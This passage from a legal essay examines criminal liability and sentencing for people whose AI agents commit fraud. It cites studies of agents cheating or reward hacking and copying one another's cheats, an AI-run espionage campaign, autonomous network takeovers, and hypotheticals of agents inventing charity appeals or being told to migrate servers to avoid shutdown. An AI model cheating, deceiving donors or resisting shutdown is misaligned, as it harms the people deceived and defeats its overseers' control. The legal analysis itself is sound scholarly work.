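Even with the most reliable model, at least one instance of cheating becomes more likely than not after 87 runs. A delegator who considers only the risk of a single run could badly underestimate the risk of the whole campaign.

These rates are uncertain. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one episode would be 70% at the bottom of that interval and over 99.9% at the top.

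The calculation also assumes that every run carries the same risk. A model could average 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never cheating in the other 24. If fundraising resembled that one scenario, a delegator with 100 runs would almost certainly see cheating, but if it resembled any of the others, they would see none. A delegator might therefore learn more from a few trial runs on the actual task than from a published average.

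Runs are also not independent if agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents' shared record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Copying doesn't change the chance that at least one agent cheats, because there is nothing to copy until one does, but it could turn one false appeal into many in the same campaign. Catching the first cheat may not be enough to prevent this, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

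Gray Swan built its scenarios as tests, and agents may behave differently in ordinary work. Zhang's rate of around 2% comes from real sessions and lies between the two lower rates in the table. However, it measures something slightly different and covers only coding.

A more serious limitation is that cheating is not a crime. The agent that deleted another team's file did something its user would not have wanted, but it defrauded nobody. Nobody knows what share of cheating would be an offence if a human did it. If the share were, for illustration, one in twenty, the chance of at least one such episode in 100 runs would be about 4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 19% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 92% for Grok 4.7. The choice of model would then matter much more than it seems to in the 100-run row of the table.

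The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, and a substantial risk can still be justifiable. A surgeon may reasonably perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patients would otherwise die. A delegator who wants to raise money faster has a much weaker reason for taking risks, especially if easy precautions are available, such as telling the agents not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more. A delegator who tells the agents to stay honest therefore takes a useful precaution, but cannot assume that it eliminates the risk.

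Recklessness also requires the delegator to be aware of the risk. People who run a charity campaign are unlikely to have read Gray Swan's results, but they may well have heard that AI agents sometimes break rules. Axios reported in July 2026 that every model the AI Security Institute had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute counts an action as cheating if it was out of scope or explicitly prohibited, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A prosecutor could use such coverage to argue that a delegator must have known of the risk. It would be weaker evidence than a warning in the delegator's own log, because it isn't about these agents or this task.

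Courts should be careful about finding knowledge rather than recklessness just because a delegator ran an agent many times. At the rate for Grok 4.7, at least one episode of cheating in 100 runs is practically certain. But a company that builds enough bridges can also be practically certain that a worker will eventually die, and we don't usually say that it knowingly kills the worker. The certainty comes from adding up many separate risks, each of which may be worth taking. It is better to ask whether the delegator was justified in running the whole campaign with that model and those checks. Using a model that cheats in half its runs, with nobody looking at the results, would be hard to justify.

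As evidence of cheating accumulates, any delegator will find it harder to say that they could not have foreseen a lie of some kind. The delegator in version C could not have foreseen how these agents would get past the list of approved facts and the regular samples, but a court might describe the risk more broadly, as the agents lying in some way. The delegator would then have to rely more on the care they took. Checking samples regularly cannot prevent the first false appeal, but it makes thousands of them much less likely, and a delegator who has reduced the risk in this way is not consciously disregarding it.

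### Objective standards

All the approaches so far depend on what the delegator actually thought. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would use objective standards instead. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could avoid it by acting through AI programs, which have no intentions. They say the law could presume that the people behind an AI program intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them liable even without fault (strict liability).

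These standards lead to different results. If the law presumed intent, the delegator in version B might be guilty of the same fraud as the delegator in version A, provided the lies were foreseeable. Under a duty of reasonable care, the delegator in version B would also be liable, but for carelessness. Under strict liability, the delegator in version C would be liable too.

Ayres and Balkin argue that requirements about mental states protect human freedom, for example by letting journalists write about public figures without fear of being sued for an honest mistake. They argue that AI programs have no freedom to protect, so they do not need these requirements. This is a good argument in defamation and copyright, where Ayres and Balkin find their examples and the usual remedy is money. It is weaker in criminal law, because the human delegator is the one who goes to prison, and the requirements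 protect that person's freedom.

American constitutional law is also an obstacle to the presumption. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. Jurors may still infer intent from the facts of the case, as they did with Coscia, but a delegator must be able to contest that inference by pointing to honest instructions and regular checks.

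Another of Ayres and Balkin's ideas would transfer more easily. They suggest that an AI company should have a defence to copyright infringement if it has taken a series of reasonable steps to reduce infringement. A similar defence for delegators would protect version C and give careful users some certainty about what the law expects, which would be valuable when agents' mistakes are so hard to predict.

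### Liability without fault

Krook worries about gaps in criminal liability and therefore proposes strict liability for users in cases of "common knowledge risks", and for people who carry out jobs for an agent. Krook assesses four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker) in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 outcomes is a clear case of criminal liability, ten depend on facts such as what the person knew, and in nine the party is not liable. These numbers make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute. The count also doesn't account for how common each scenario is.

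The proposal's effect depends on how broadly the law describes the risk. Most people know that AI agents sometimes make false statements, but not that a particular agent will invent a children's ward when donations are slow. If the broad description is enough, the rule covers almost anything an agent might do wrong, and the delegator in version C would be guilty despite taking every reasonable precaution. If the law requires the specific description, the rule would mostly apply to delegators who had some warning, many of whom are already reckless or negligent.

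Supporters of strict liability could reply that it gives delegators a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet. It also means prosecutors don't have to prove what someone was thinking. But a fine or an order to repay donors can do much of this without a criminal conviction. Convicting the delegator in version C would condemn someone who could not have been legally required to do anything differently, except perhaps to avoid using AI agents at all.

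A narrower kind of strict liability might be easier to defend. Coco discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, taking into account the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could eliminate the harm, and how unusual the activity is. This might cover an autonomous cyberweapon, but it would not cover fundraising emails, which are neither unusual nor especially dangerous.

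Krook also suggests a separate offence for users who knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails, the restrictions developers build in to prevent illegal behaviour. Unlike strict liability, this offence punishes people for something they did deliberately. It would help in version A if the delegator had to trick the agents into writing fraudulent appeals, because the prompts would show what the delegator was trying to do. It wouldn't help in versions B and C, because those delegators didn't bypass any guardrails.

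### Is negligence enough for a serious crime?

Peterson and Nolette doubt that existing criminal law can reach someone who merely failed to supervise an AI agent. They imagine a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the federal government and tells it to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent infers that the hospital needs more money to survive and begins to use inaccurate billing codes that inflate the payments. A person who did this knowingly and wilfully would be committing health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. Peterson and Nolette think that the people at the hospital were at worst negligent for failing to catch the agent's errors, and that negligence does not satisfy the statute.

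They are right about the statute, though the hospital staff may have been worse than negligent. Someone who tells an agent to maximise receipts, has read about agents that cheat, and never checks a bill could be consciously taking a substantial risk. The prosecution would still fail, because the statute requires knowledge and recklessness falls short of that. Better evidence about how often agents cheat can help to prove recklessness, but it is little help under a statute that requires more.

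Peterson and Nolette describe current law and do not argue that it has to stay this way. They expect jurors to become more familiar with AI agents, and think a jury might eventually find that people like the hospital staff acted "knowingly" or "wilfully". Closing the gap that way would be worrying, because it would stretch the meaning of words that apply to everyone else too. They also suggest that legislatures could openly lower the required mental state for some crimes to gross negligence or negligence, or remove it altogether. Federal food and drug law provides a precedent, since it allows company officers to be found guilty of misdemeanours without personal fault.

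The objection in principle is that a negligent person has not chosen to do wrong, yet a prison sentence for fraud would condemn them as a swindler. This objection is strong when the sentence is long and the offence's name implies dishonesty, but it is less persuasive as a reason to rule out all punishment, because criminal law already punishes negligent killing, although less severely than reckless killing. Peterson and Nolette cite an Iowa appeal decision that allows criminal punishment for someone else's act only if the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent.

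A legislature that wanted to punish the delegator who never opened the log could therefore create a separate offence of grossly negligent supervision of an AI agent, with a much lower maximum penalty than fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that checking the log was an obvious precaution and that leaving it unread was a gross departure from reasonable care. In the meantime, the donors could sue for ordinary negligence. Peterson and Nolette point out that some civil statutes double or triple the damages, which may be enough to make delegators check their agents' work without sending anyone to prison.

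## Deciding whether reduced control should lower the sentence

Once a court has found the delegator guilty, the judge has to decide whether leaving so much to the agents justifies a shorter sentence. A defence lawyer could argue that the delegator never chose a particular victim, intended less harm than the agents caused, or trusted a developer who had promised the agents were safe.

### Credit the offender has already had

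Before shortening a sentence for one of these reasons, a judge should check whether the conviction already reflects it. A negligent killer, for example, already starts six offence levels below a reckless one, so one who asks for leniency because they didn't see the danger is asking for the same reduction twice. If the delegator in version B is guilty only of some lesser offence of recklessness, the judge should not shorten the sentence again on the ground that the delegator never meant to deceive anyone.

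The federal fraud guideline also excludes financial losses that weren't reasonably foreseeable. If the agents in version A emptied donors' bank accounts in a way nobody could have predicted, the judge should leave that money out of the calculation. But the guideline counts in full any loss that the delegator could have foreseen and hoped to avoid, so people can still argue about how unwanted harm should affect the sentence.

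The argument about victims is weaker. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Adequacy of Federal Sentencing Guideline Penalties for Computer Fraud and Vandalism Offenses* (1996) describes a two-level increase, which adds about 25% to prison time, for offenders who target people they knew or should have known were unusually vulnerable. A delegator who lets the agents pick the donors may avoid that increase, but this is no reason to go below the normal sentence, just as it wouldn't be for someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge without choosing a victim. Because "should have known" is enough, a delegator who tells the agents to concentrate on whoever gives most readily could still face the increase if the agents end up targeting people with dementia.

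### A program that got away from its author

The best-known case of unwanted harm from a program acting on its own long predates AI agents. In October 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that computer networks were poorly secured, and designed the worm to spread widely while using little computing time.

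Too many copies on one computer would make it crash, so the worm first checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report that they did, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He expected few repeat visits, and thought that computers would lose their copies when people shut them down, typically every week or two.

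He badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. Seven positive checks between shutdowns would add one harmless copy to a computer, but 700 would add 100, and each copy could go on to check other computers.

Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide the connection with Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm immobilised an estimated 6,000 computers, according to the Roanoke Times (1990), and dealing with it cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

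The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed, largely because Congress had stated the mental state separately for access and damage in the 1984 version, but only once in the 1986 version. The jury could therefore convict Morris without deciding whether he meant to stop anyone from using their computer.

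Morris would have been guilty of the same offence if he had set out to crash 6,000 computers. So if he deserved any credit for wanting to avoid damage, the judge had to give it at sentencing.

### Why Morris did not go to prison

Morris faced up to five years in prison. Judge Howard Munson sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision. The fullest account of the judge's reasons is *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (Computer Underground Digest, 1990), by Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer and fellow Cornell student who watched the hearing.

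The report prepared for the judge used the guideline for fraud and deceit, with points added for Morris's special skills, which gave a sentence of just under two years in prison. Kestenbaum thought the figure was 21 months but wasn't sure. Morris's lawyer replied that his client had not been greedy or deceitful, and that the guideline for destroying property, which has a lower starting score, fit better. The prosecutor acknowledged that the judge might want to depart from the guidelines but asked for at least some jail time. Munson then said that none of the guidelines applied to the case or was even analogous to it, which left him free to use his discretion. Business Insider's *How The 'Computer Wizard' Who Created The First Internet Virus Got Off* quotes a New York Times report that he said "the characteristics of this case were not fraud and deceit".

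So Judge Munson's stated reason was that Morris had not done anything like a fraud. He does not say in either account that people deserve less punishment when they lose control of a program. His reason explains why he set the guidelines aside, but not why he then chose probation over a short prison term. Kestenbaum thought it helped that Morris had no history of crime or greed and seemed very unlikely to do it again. Chiappa (2017), in *Happy birthday, Morris Worm!*, recalls organising a filing on the sentence from a group of internet engineers. He thought prison would be wrong partly because the worm had not damaged or stolen any data, but he doesn't know whether the filing made much difference. Business Insider points to Morris's attempt to stop the worm. That would be a good reason for leniency, but these accounts don't attribute it to Munson.

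The Sentencing Commission later accepted part of Munson's point. In its 1996 report, it conceded that computer damage crimes were not true frauds, although judges were still sentencing them under the fraud guideline. The Commission found 40 offenders sentenced under that guideline mainly for computer fraud or damage, and 19 of them had received probation. But Congress had just told the Commission to ensure that everyone convicted of these offences would face at least six months in prison, including people who were only reckless about the damage.

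Two later cases help to separate losing control from not intending harm. The man who wrote the Melissa virus received 20 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). Jeffrey Lee Parson, who sent out a variant of the Blaster worm, received 18 months, according to the Department of Justice (2005). Both men released programs that spread by themselves, so they had no more control than Morris over which computers were hit, yet they went to prison and he did not. The obvious difference is that both were convicted of intending to cause damage. Three cases over 15 years can't prove much, especially as the law changed in between, but they suggest that not intending harm is a better argument for leniency than losing control.

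### Drivers who trusted the car

Automated driving cases are a more recent example of people letting a machine act for them. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching a television show and said she was looking at work messages.

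Vasquez's lawyer asked for only six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, concluded that her inattention was the main cause but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. Uber had turned off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on the backup driver instead. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not alert Vasquez, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) adds that Uber's software did nothing about "automation complacency", the tendency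 to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 when his car left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 mph, ran a red light and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years of probation with 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. He also had to pay more than $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023).

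In The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith accepts both the argument that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle and the argument that there is no evidence Aziz Riad intended to kill anyone. The lack of intent is a weak reason for a lower sentence because the charge already accounted for it. If Aziz Riad had meant to kill, he would have been charged with murder.

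His reliance on the car gave him a better argument. Tesla says on its website that drivers must supervise Autopilot, but critics say its marketing implies they don't have to. Six months after the sentence, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. But crash data showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the collision.

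Neither case shows that automation led to a lighter sentence. Both sentences followed plea deals, and drivers of ordinary cars also sometimes get probation after a fatal crash. The cases do show how limited an argument based on reliance can be. Vasquez's employer paid her to watch the road, and Tesla told Aziz Riad to watch it, so neither could say that anyone had promised them they didn't have to. A delegator is in much the same position when a developer sells a fundraising agent with a warning to check its work.

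A delegator whose developer did make such a promise has a stronger claim. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose dividing culpability among developers, deployers and users, partly by examining the AI system's safety features. Examining those features could help a judge compare what the developer promised with what it built. But a developer can deserve a great deal of blame without the delegator deserving any less. If the developer in version B had guaranteed honest appeals, the guarantee would help excuse the delegator's decision to release the agents. It would not excuse ignoring the log, because the warnings gave the delegator a reason to stop believing the guarantee.

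### When the law lets people stop watching

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance when a driver may rely on the car. It defines the "user-in-charge" as someone who sits in an approved self-driving car, in a position to take control, while the car drives itself. This person is not guilty of offences arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light, so a court has no need to consider mitigation.

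The immunity depends on official approval. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions, without anyone monitoring it so they can step in immediately. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to require driving as safe as that of a careful and competent human, which it describes as a higher standard than average driving. A person loses the immunity if they knowingly use the self-driving feature outside the approved conditions after they or someone else tampered with the car to make this possible.

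The user also has a clearly defined duty. The car may issue a "transition demand", requiring the user to take control by the end of a set period. The period must be long enough for the user to get ready, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. If the user hasn't taken over by then, the immunity normally stops, but it continues for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. Users must also make a basic check before they start, since it is an offence to use a car whose condition would obviously make it dangerous.

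Finally, somebody else takes responsibility. Every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body with general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job. The government can suspend or withdraw the car's approval if the car breaks traffic rules, but users who couldn't reasonably have known about the suspension or withdrawal keep their immunity.

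CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation of the scheme, including the approval of cars. From 7 January 2027, companies will face restrictions on marketing driver aids as if they were self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. These restrictions should make it easier to tell whether a driver's trust in a car was reasonable.

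A delegator with fundraising agents has none of this protection. No official has tested the agents for honesty, no rule says when the delegator must step in, and no other body has agreed to answer for what the agents do. The law should therefore not give the delegator the same immunity without the same conditions. But a judge can use the conditions to assess how reasonable the delegator's trust was. Independent testing of the agents, a system of alerts and a contract making the developer responsible for monitoring would be good grounds for a lower sentence, provided the delegator responded to the alerts. The warnings in version B's log were a kind of transition demand, and the delegator ignored them.

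### Giving up the chance to stop

Cases about spring guns, which fire when an intruder opens a door, support the opposite conclusion. Edward Briney and his wife owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that had been broken into several times. They wired a shotgun to a bedroom door, and Briney aimed it low to hit an intruder's legs. It badly injured Marvin Katko, who had come looking for old bottles and fruit jars. Briney testified that he did not intend to injure anyone. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a civil case, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. Nobody may shoot a trespasser just to protect an empty house, and owners may not use a device to do what the law would forbid them to do in person.

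In the criminal case *People v. Ceballos* (1974), Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol in his garage after noticing signs of a burglary, and it shot an unarmed 16-year-old in the face. Ceballos argued that he would have been entitled to shoot a burglar if he had been there. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because this burglary did not threaten anyone's life. It also refused to let people rely on that argument when they use a deadly device. It reasoned that someone who is present may realise there is no need to shoot, whereas a device is "without mercy or discretion" and could just as easily kill a child or a firefighter.

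On this reasoning, the distance from the donors that the delegator cites in asking for leniency is part of what the delegator did wrong. A human swindler on the telephone might learn that a donor is about to give away the rent money, and relent. The delegator in version A gave up that chance 40,000 times.

However, an AI agent can distinguish between people better than a spring gun can. A delegator can tell it to refuse large gifts from people who seem confused, and it may follow that instruction more reliably than a tired human would. Giving up personal control is much worse when the machine can't tell one victim from another. The spring-gun cases also concern a defence, not the length of a sentence. Ceballos's defence failed and he lost his appeal, but the trial judge had given him probation.

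### A test for lost control

The cases are easier to reconcile if the judge asks what replaced the control the delegator gave up. Lost control should lower the sentence if the delegator had good reason to believe that something else would prevent or limit the harm. It should raise the sentence if the delegator gave up control so that nobody could stop the agents, or knew that someone might need to stop them and deliberately left no way to do so. Otherwise it should make no difference, because delegating is in itself neither an excuse nor an additional wrong.

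Suppose the delegator in version A wanted $50,000 and set the payment account to close once it had received that much. The account stays open because of a fault at the bank, and the agents take $600,000. The delegator deserves the full punishment for a $50,000 fraud, but has a reasonable claim to leniency for the other $550,000. A delegator who set no limit and later says they only wanted $50,000 has a much weaker claim, because anyone can say that after an arrest. A limit set beforehand is evidence that the delegator did not intend to take more.

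Suppose the delegator had told the agents to move to new servers if anyone tried to shut them down. This instruction should lengthen the sentence, because it takes away other people's chance to prevent harm as well as the delegator's own. Morris did something similar when he made his worm hard to detect and programmed it to copy itself every seventh time a computer answered that it already had a copy. He deserved credit for trying to limit the copying, but less than if he had left programmers a simple way to protect their computers.

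The judge still has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If the prosecutor proved the recklessness needed for a conviction by showing that the delegator had switched off the agents' warnings, that fact should not normally increase the sentence as well.

The test also applies to what the delegator did after the release. Morris deserves credit for trying to stop the worm once he understood what it was doing. So does a delegator who shuts down the agents and warns donors at the first sign of trouble, even if the warning reaches some donors too late. The delegator in version B can claim lost control only for the period before the warnings appeared in the log. After that, the delegator could have switched the agents off but chose to leave them running.

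## Deciding whether greater harm should raise the sentence

A prosecutor asking for a long sentence in version A would probably start with the 3,000 donors. One person writing appeals by hand would have reached only a few of them, so the agents made a much larger fraud possible. According to the amplification argument, this is a reason to punish the delegator more.

The argument can mean that people who cause more harm deserve more punishment, whether or not they use agents. It can also mean that people deserve extra punishment for using agents, beyond what the harm warrants. Federal sentencing already applies the first idea, but the second would be new.

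### AI as a firearm

Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official in the US Department of Justice, gave the best-known version of the argument in a speech at Oxford in February 2024 (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*). She pointed out that American law has long increased the penalties for crimes committed with a gun, because guns make crimes more dangerous, and argued that AI can also make crimes more dangerous. She said federal prosecutors would therefore seek stiffer sentences where the misuse of AI made an offence "significantly more dangerous", and that the department would try to change existing sentencing enhancements if they proved inadequate.

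Morrison Foerster's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Announces DOJ's Approach to AI* describes this as a plan to seek longer sentences for people convicted of crimes involving AI. Monaco's own wording was narrower, since a swindler who uses AI only to correct the spelling in a letter has committed a crime involving AI but hasn't made it significantly more dangerous. The next month, at a conference on white-collar crime, she spoke of AI "deliberately misused" to make a crime significantly more serious, according to Security Boulevard's *DOJ Warns Using AI in Crimes Will Mean Harsher Sentences* (2024). That wording would cover version A but probably not version B, in which the delegator was reckless.

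Lawyers on JD Supra complained that the Oxford speech gave little guidance on how the plan would work or whether courts would accept it. Monaco left office in January 2025, and the Justice Department now keeps the speech in an archive of material that may be outdated, so current prosecutors may not follow it. The comparison with guns is still worth considering because it is the simplest argument for punishing people more for using AI.

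There is good reason to punish the use of a gun separately, because it adds a danger that the rest of the sentence might not reflect. Someone who robs a shop of $500 at gunpoint takes no more than an unarmed robber but is much more likely to kill the shopkeeper. If nobody gets hurt, the amount stolen does not reflect that danger. In a fraud, AI agents mainly increase how many people are deceived and how much money is taken, and the federal sentencing guidelines already account for both.

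The comparison works better when agents create a danger but the feared harm never happens. Suppose the fundraising agents had broken into a hospital's computers to look for generous donors, and could easily have shut down equipment on the wards. If they did no damage, the financial loss would not measure the risk to patients, just as the $500 does not measure the risk to the shopkeeper.

Gun law is also strict about accidents. Federal law requires at least five extra years in prison for using or carrying a gun in a violent or drug-trafficking crime, seven if the offender brandishes it, and ten if it goes off. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), a bank robber's gun went off by accident and hurt nobody, and the US Supreme Court held that the ten-year minimum still applied. On that approach, the delegator in version A would get little sympathy for saying that the agents went further than expected.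 But the robber had already chosen to threaten people with a loaded gun. Applying the same rule in version B would be much harsher, because that delegator had not chosen to commit a crime.

Using a gun doesn't raise the sentence for every crime, and many of the weapon increases in the federal guidelines apply only to particular offences. In 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted one of them, for brandishing or threatening to use a dangerous weapon while stealing cultural heritage objects, because no court had applied it in the previous five fiscal years. Treating AI agents like guns would therefore mean identifying the offences in which agents add a danger, rather than raising the sentence for every crime in which someone used one.

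Monaco's speech also gives a reason for caution. She recalled Judge Frank Easterbrook's warning that it would be a mistake to gather every case involving a horse into a separate "law of the horse", and applied it to AI, saying that identity theft using AI is still identity theft. If she is right, a judge should check how the ordinary rules already treat a large fraud before adding to the sentence because of AI.

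### How much larger do agents make a crime?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of a real crime carried out largely by AI agents. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude worked on a stage of an attack for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes on it. If the shortest times correspond to each other, and the longest times do too, the AI worked for 24 to 30 minutes for each minute of a person's time.

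These figures measure how much work people handed over, not how much extra harm resulted. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about the 80–90% figure. The group was also well funded, so we can't infer from its campaign what an ordinary criminal could do. Anthropic thinks that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but its report gives no example of such a group doing so.

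The attackers would have had trouble claiming that their intent was weaker. Although they delegated most of the work, they kept the most important decisions, choosing the targets and approving each move to a more serious stage, such as deciding which data to steal.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which two newer OpenAI models tried to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy without any human help. The network's design had passed a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models took over the network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on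 Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The models had advantages that a criminal might not have. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. So $168 is the price of breaking into one simulated network in favourable conditions, not a real company's network. But it suggests that the cost of the AI will do little to limit how many targets a person attacks, since 30 attempts at that price would cost about $5,000.

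Fraud statistics cover crimes that are more ordinary. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, of which 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. The victims in those complaints lost $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699.

Much of this difference comes from the kind of fraud, so it doesn't show that AI doubles the harm. Investment scams, which tend to be very expensive for victims, account for 71% of the losses in the AI complaints and 41% of losses overall. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $117,000 when they didn't. That difference of about a quarter could have other causes, such as swindlers using AI more often on wealthier people.

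The figures for charity fraud are too small to be much use. The FBI received only 662 complaints about it in 2025, and 19 of them mentioned AI. The campaign in version A deceived more than four times as many people as complained to the FBI about charity fraud all year. The example could still be realistic, because someone who gives $200 to a fake charity may never find out, and may not report it if they do.

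The FBI also thinks that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, so its count is probably too low. More fundamentally, the FBI uses complaints to count victims rather than offenders, so its figures can't measure how much harm each offender can do, which is the concern of the amplification argument. A hundred swindlers who each deceive 30 people produce the same number of victims as one who deceives 3,000. On present evidence, AI agents clearly let a few people attempt much more, but nobody knows how much more harm the typical offender does with them.

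### Results and choices

Even if agents greatly increase the harm, the delegator may not deserve a longer sentence. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Thomas Nagel gives the example of a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. People blame the driver far more if the car kills a pedestrian than if the pavement is empty, although the driver's conduct is the same in both cases.

The same thing could happen in version B. Suppose two people ignore identical warnings in their agents' logs. The payment company closes one person's account after 20 donations because of an unrelated fault. The other person's campaign continues until the agents have deceived 3,000 people.

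The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that results add to what a person deserves. One of his reasons is that people who cause a death feel much guiltier than people who only risked causing one, and we would think less of them if they didn't. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that what a person deserves depends only on their choice, including the risks they believed they were taking and their reasons for taking them, so they would treat the two delegators alike. The law has not settled on either view. The Model Penal Code generally puts an attempted crime in the same grade as the completed one, but many American states punish attempts less severely.

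Moore's point about guilt is somewhat persuasive. But the driver who killed someone could feel terrible because a person is dead, without being a worse person than the lucky driver. And a court that imprisons one delegator for much longer than the other would have trouble explaining to the one with the longer sentence what they should have done differently.

However, the two views agree about most of version A. The delegator chose to send 40,000 false appeals, which is worse than choosing to send 200, whether or not results matter in themselves. People who think only choices count can therefore accept much of the amplification argument, as long as the delegator chose the scale or at least knew the risk.

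Luck also affects the number of victims proportionally less in a larger campaign. If each appeal succeeds with probability p and donors decide independently, n appeals will produce np victims on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At the 7.5% success rate of Version A's agents, someone who writes 200 appeals by hand can expect 15 victims with a standard deviation of 3.7, a quarter of the average. An offender who sends 40,000 can expect 3,000 victims with a standard deviation of 53, less than 2% of the average. The number of victims in the larger campaign is therefore a good guide to what the delegator set out to do.

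The calculation fails if the agents' successes are not independent. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating they had seen succeed. If one fundraising agent found an unusually persuasive lie and the others copied it, the campaign might take twice as much money as the delegator expected. The final amount would then depend heavily on luck again.

A judge can reduce the problem by looking at what the delegator asked for. Instructions to AI agents often specify how many people to contact, how much money to raise and when to stop. A human gang rarely leaves such a clear record of what it intended. Where such a record exists, it is usually better evidence of the delegator's culpability than the amount the agents happened to take.

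### A reason to stop

Another argument for raising the sentence along with the harm, which economists call marginal deterrence, does not depend on what anyone deserves. The economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. To give offenders a reason to stop early, the law must raise the penalty with each further step of harm.

This matters more for fraud committed through AI agents than for most other fraud. A swindler who writes by hand has to do more work for each extra victim, and one who employs helpers has to pay them. A delegator may be able to send another 10,000 appeals by changing a number in the instructions. If sending them takes almost no extra work or money, fear of a longer sentence may be one of the few reasons not to.

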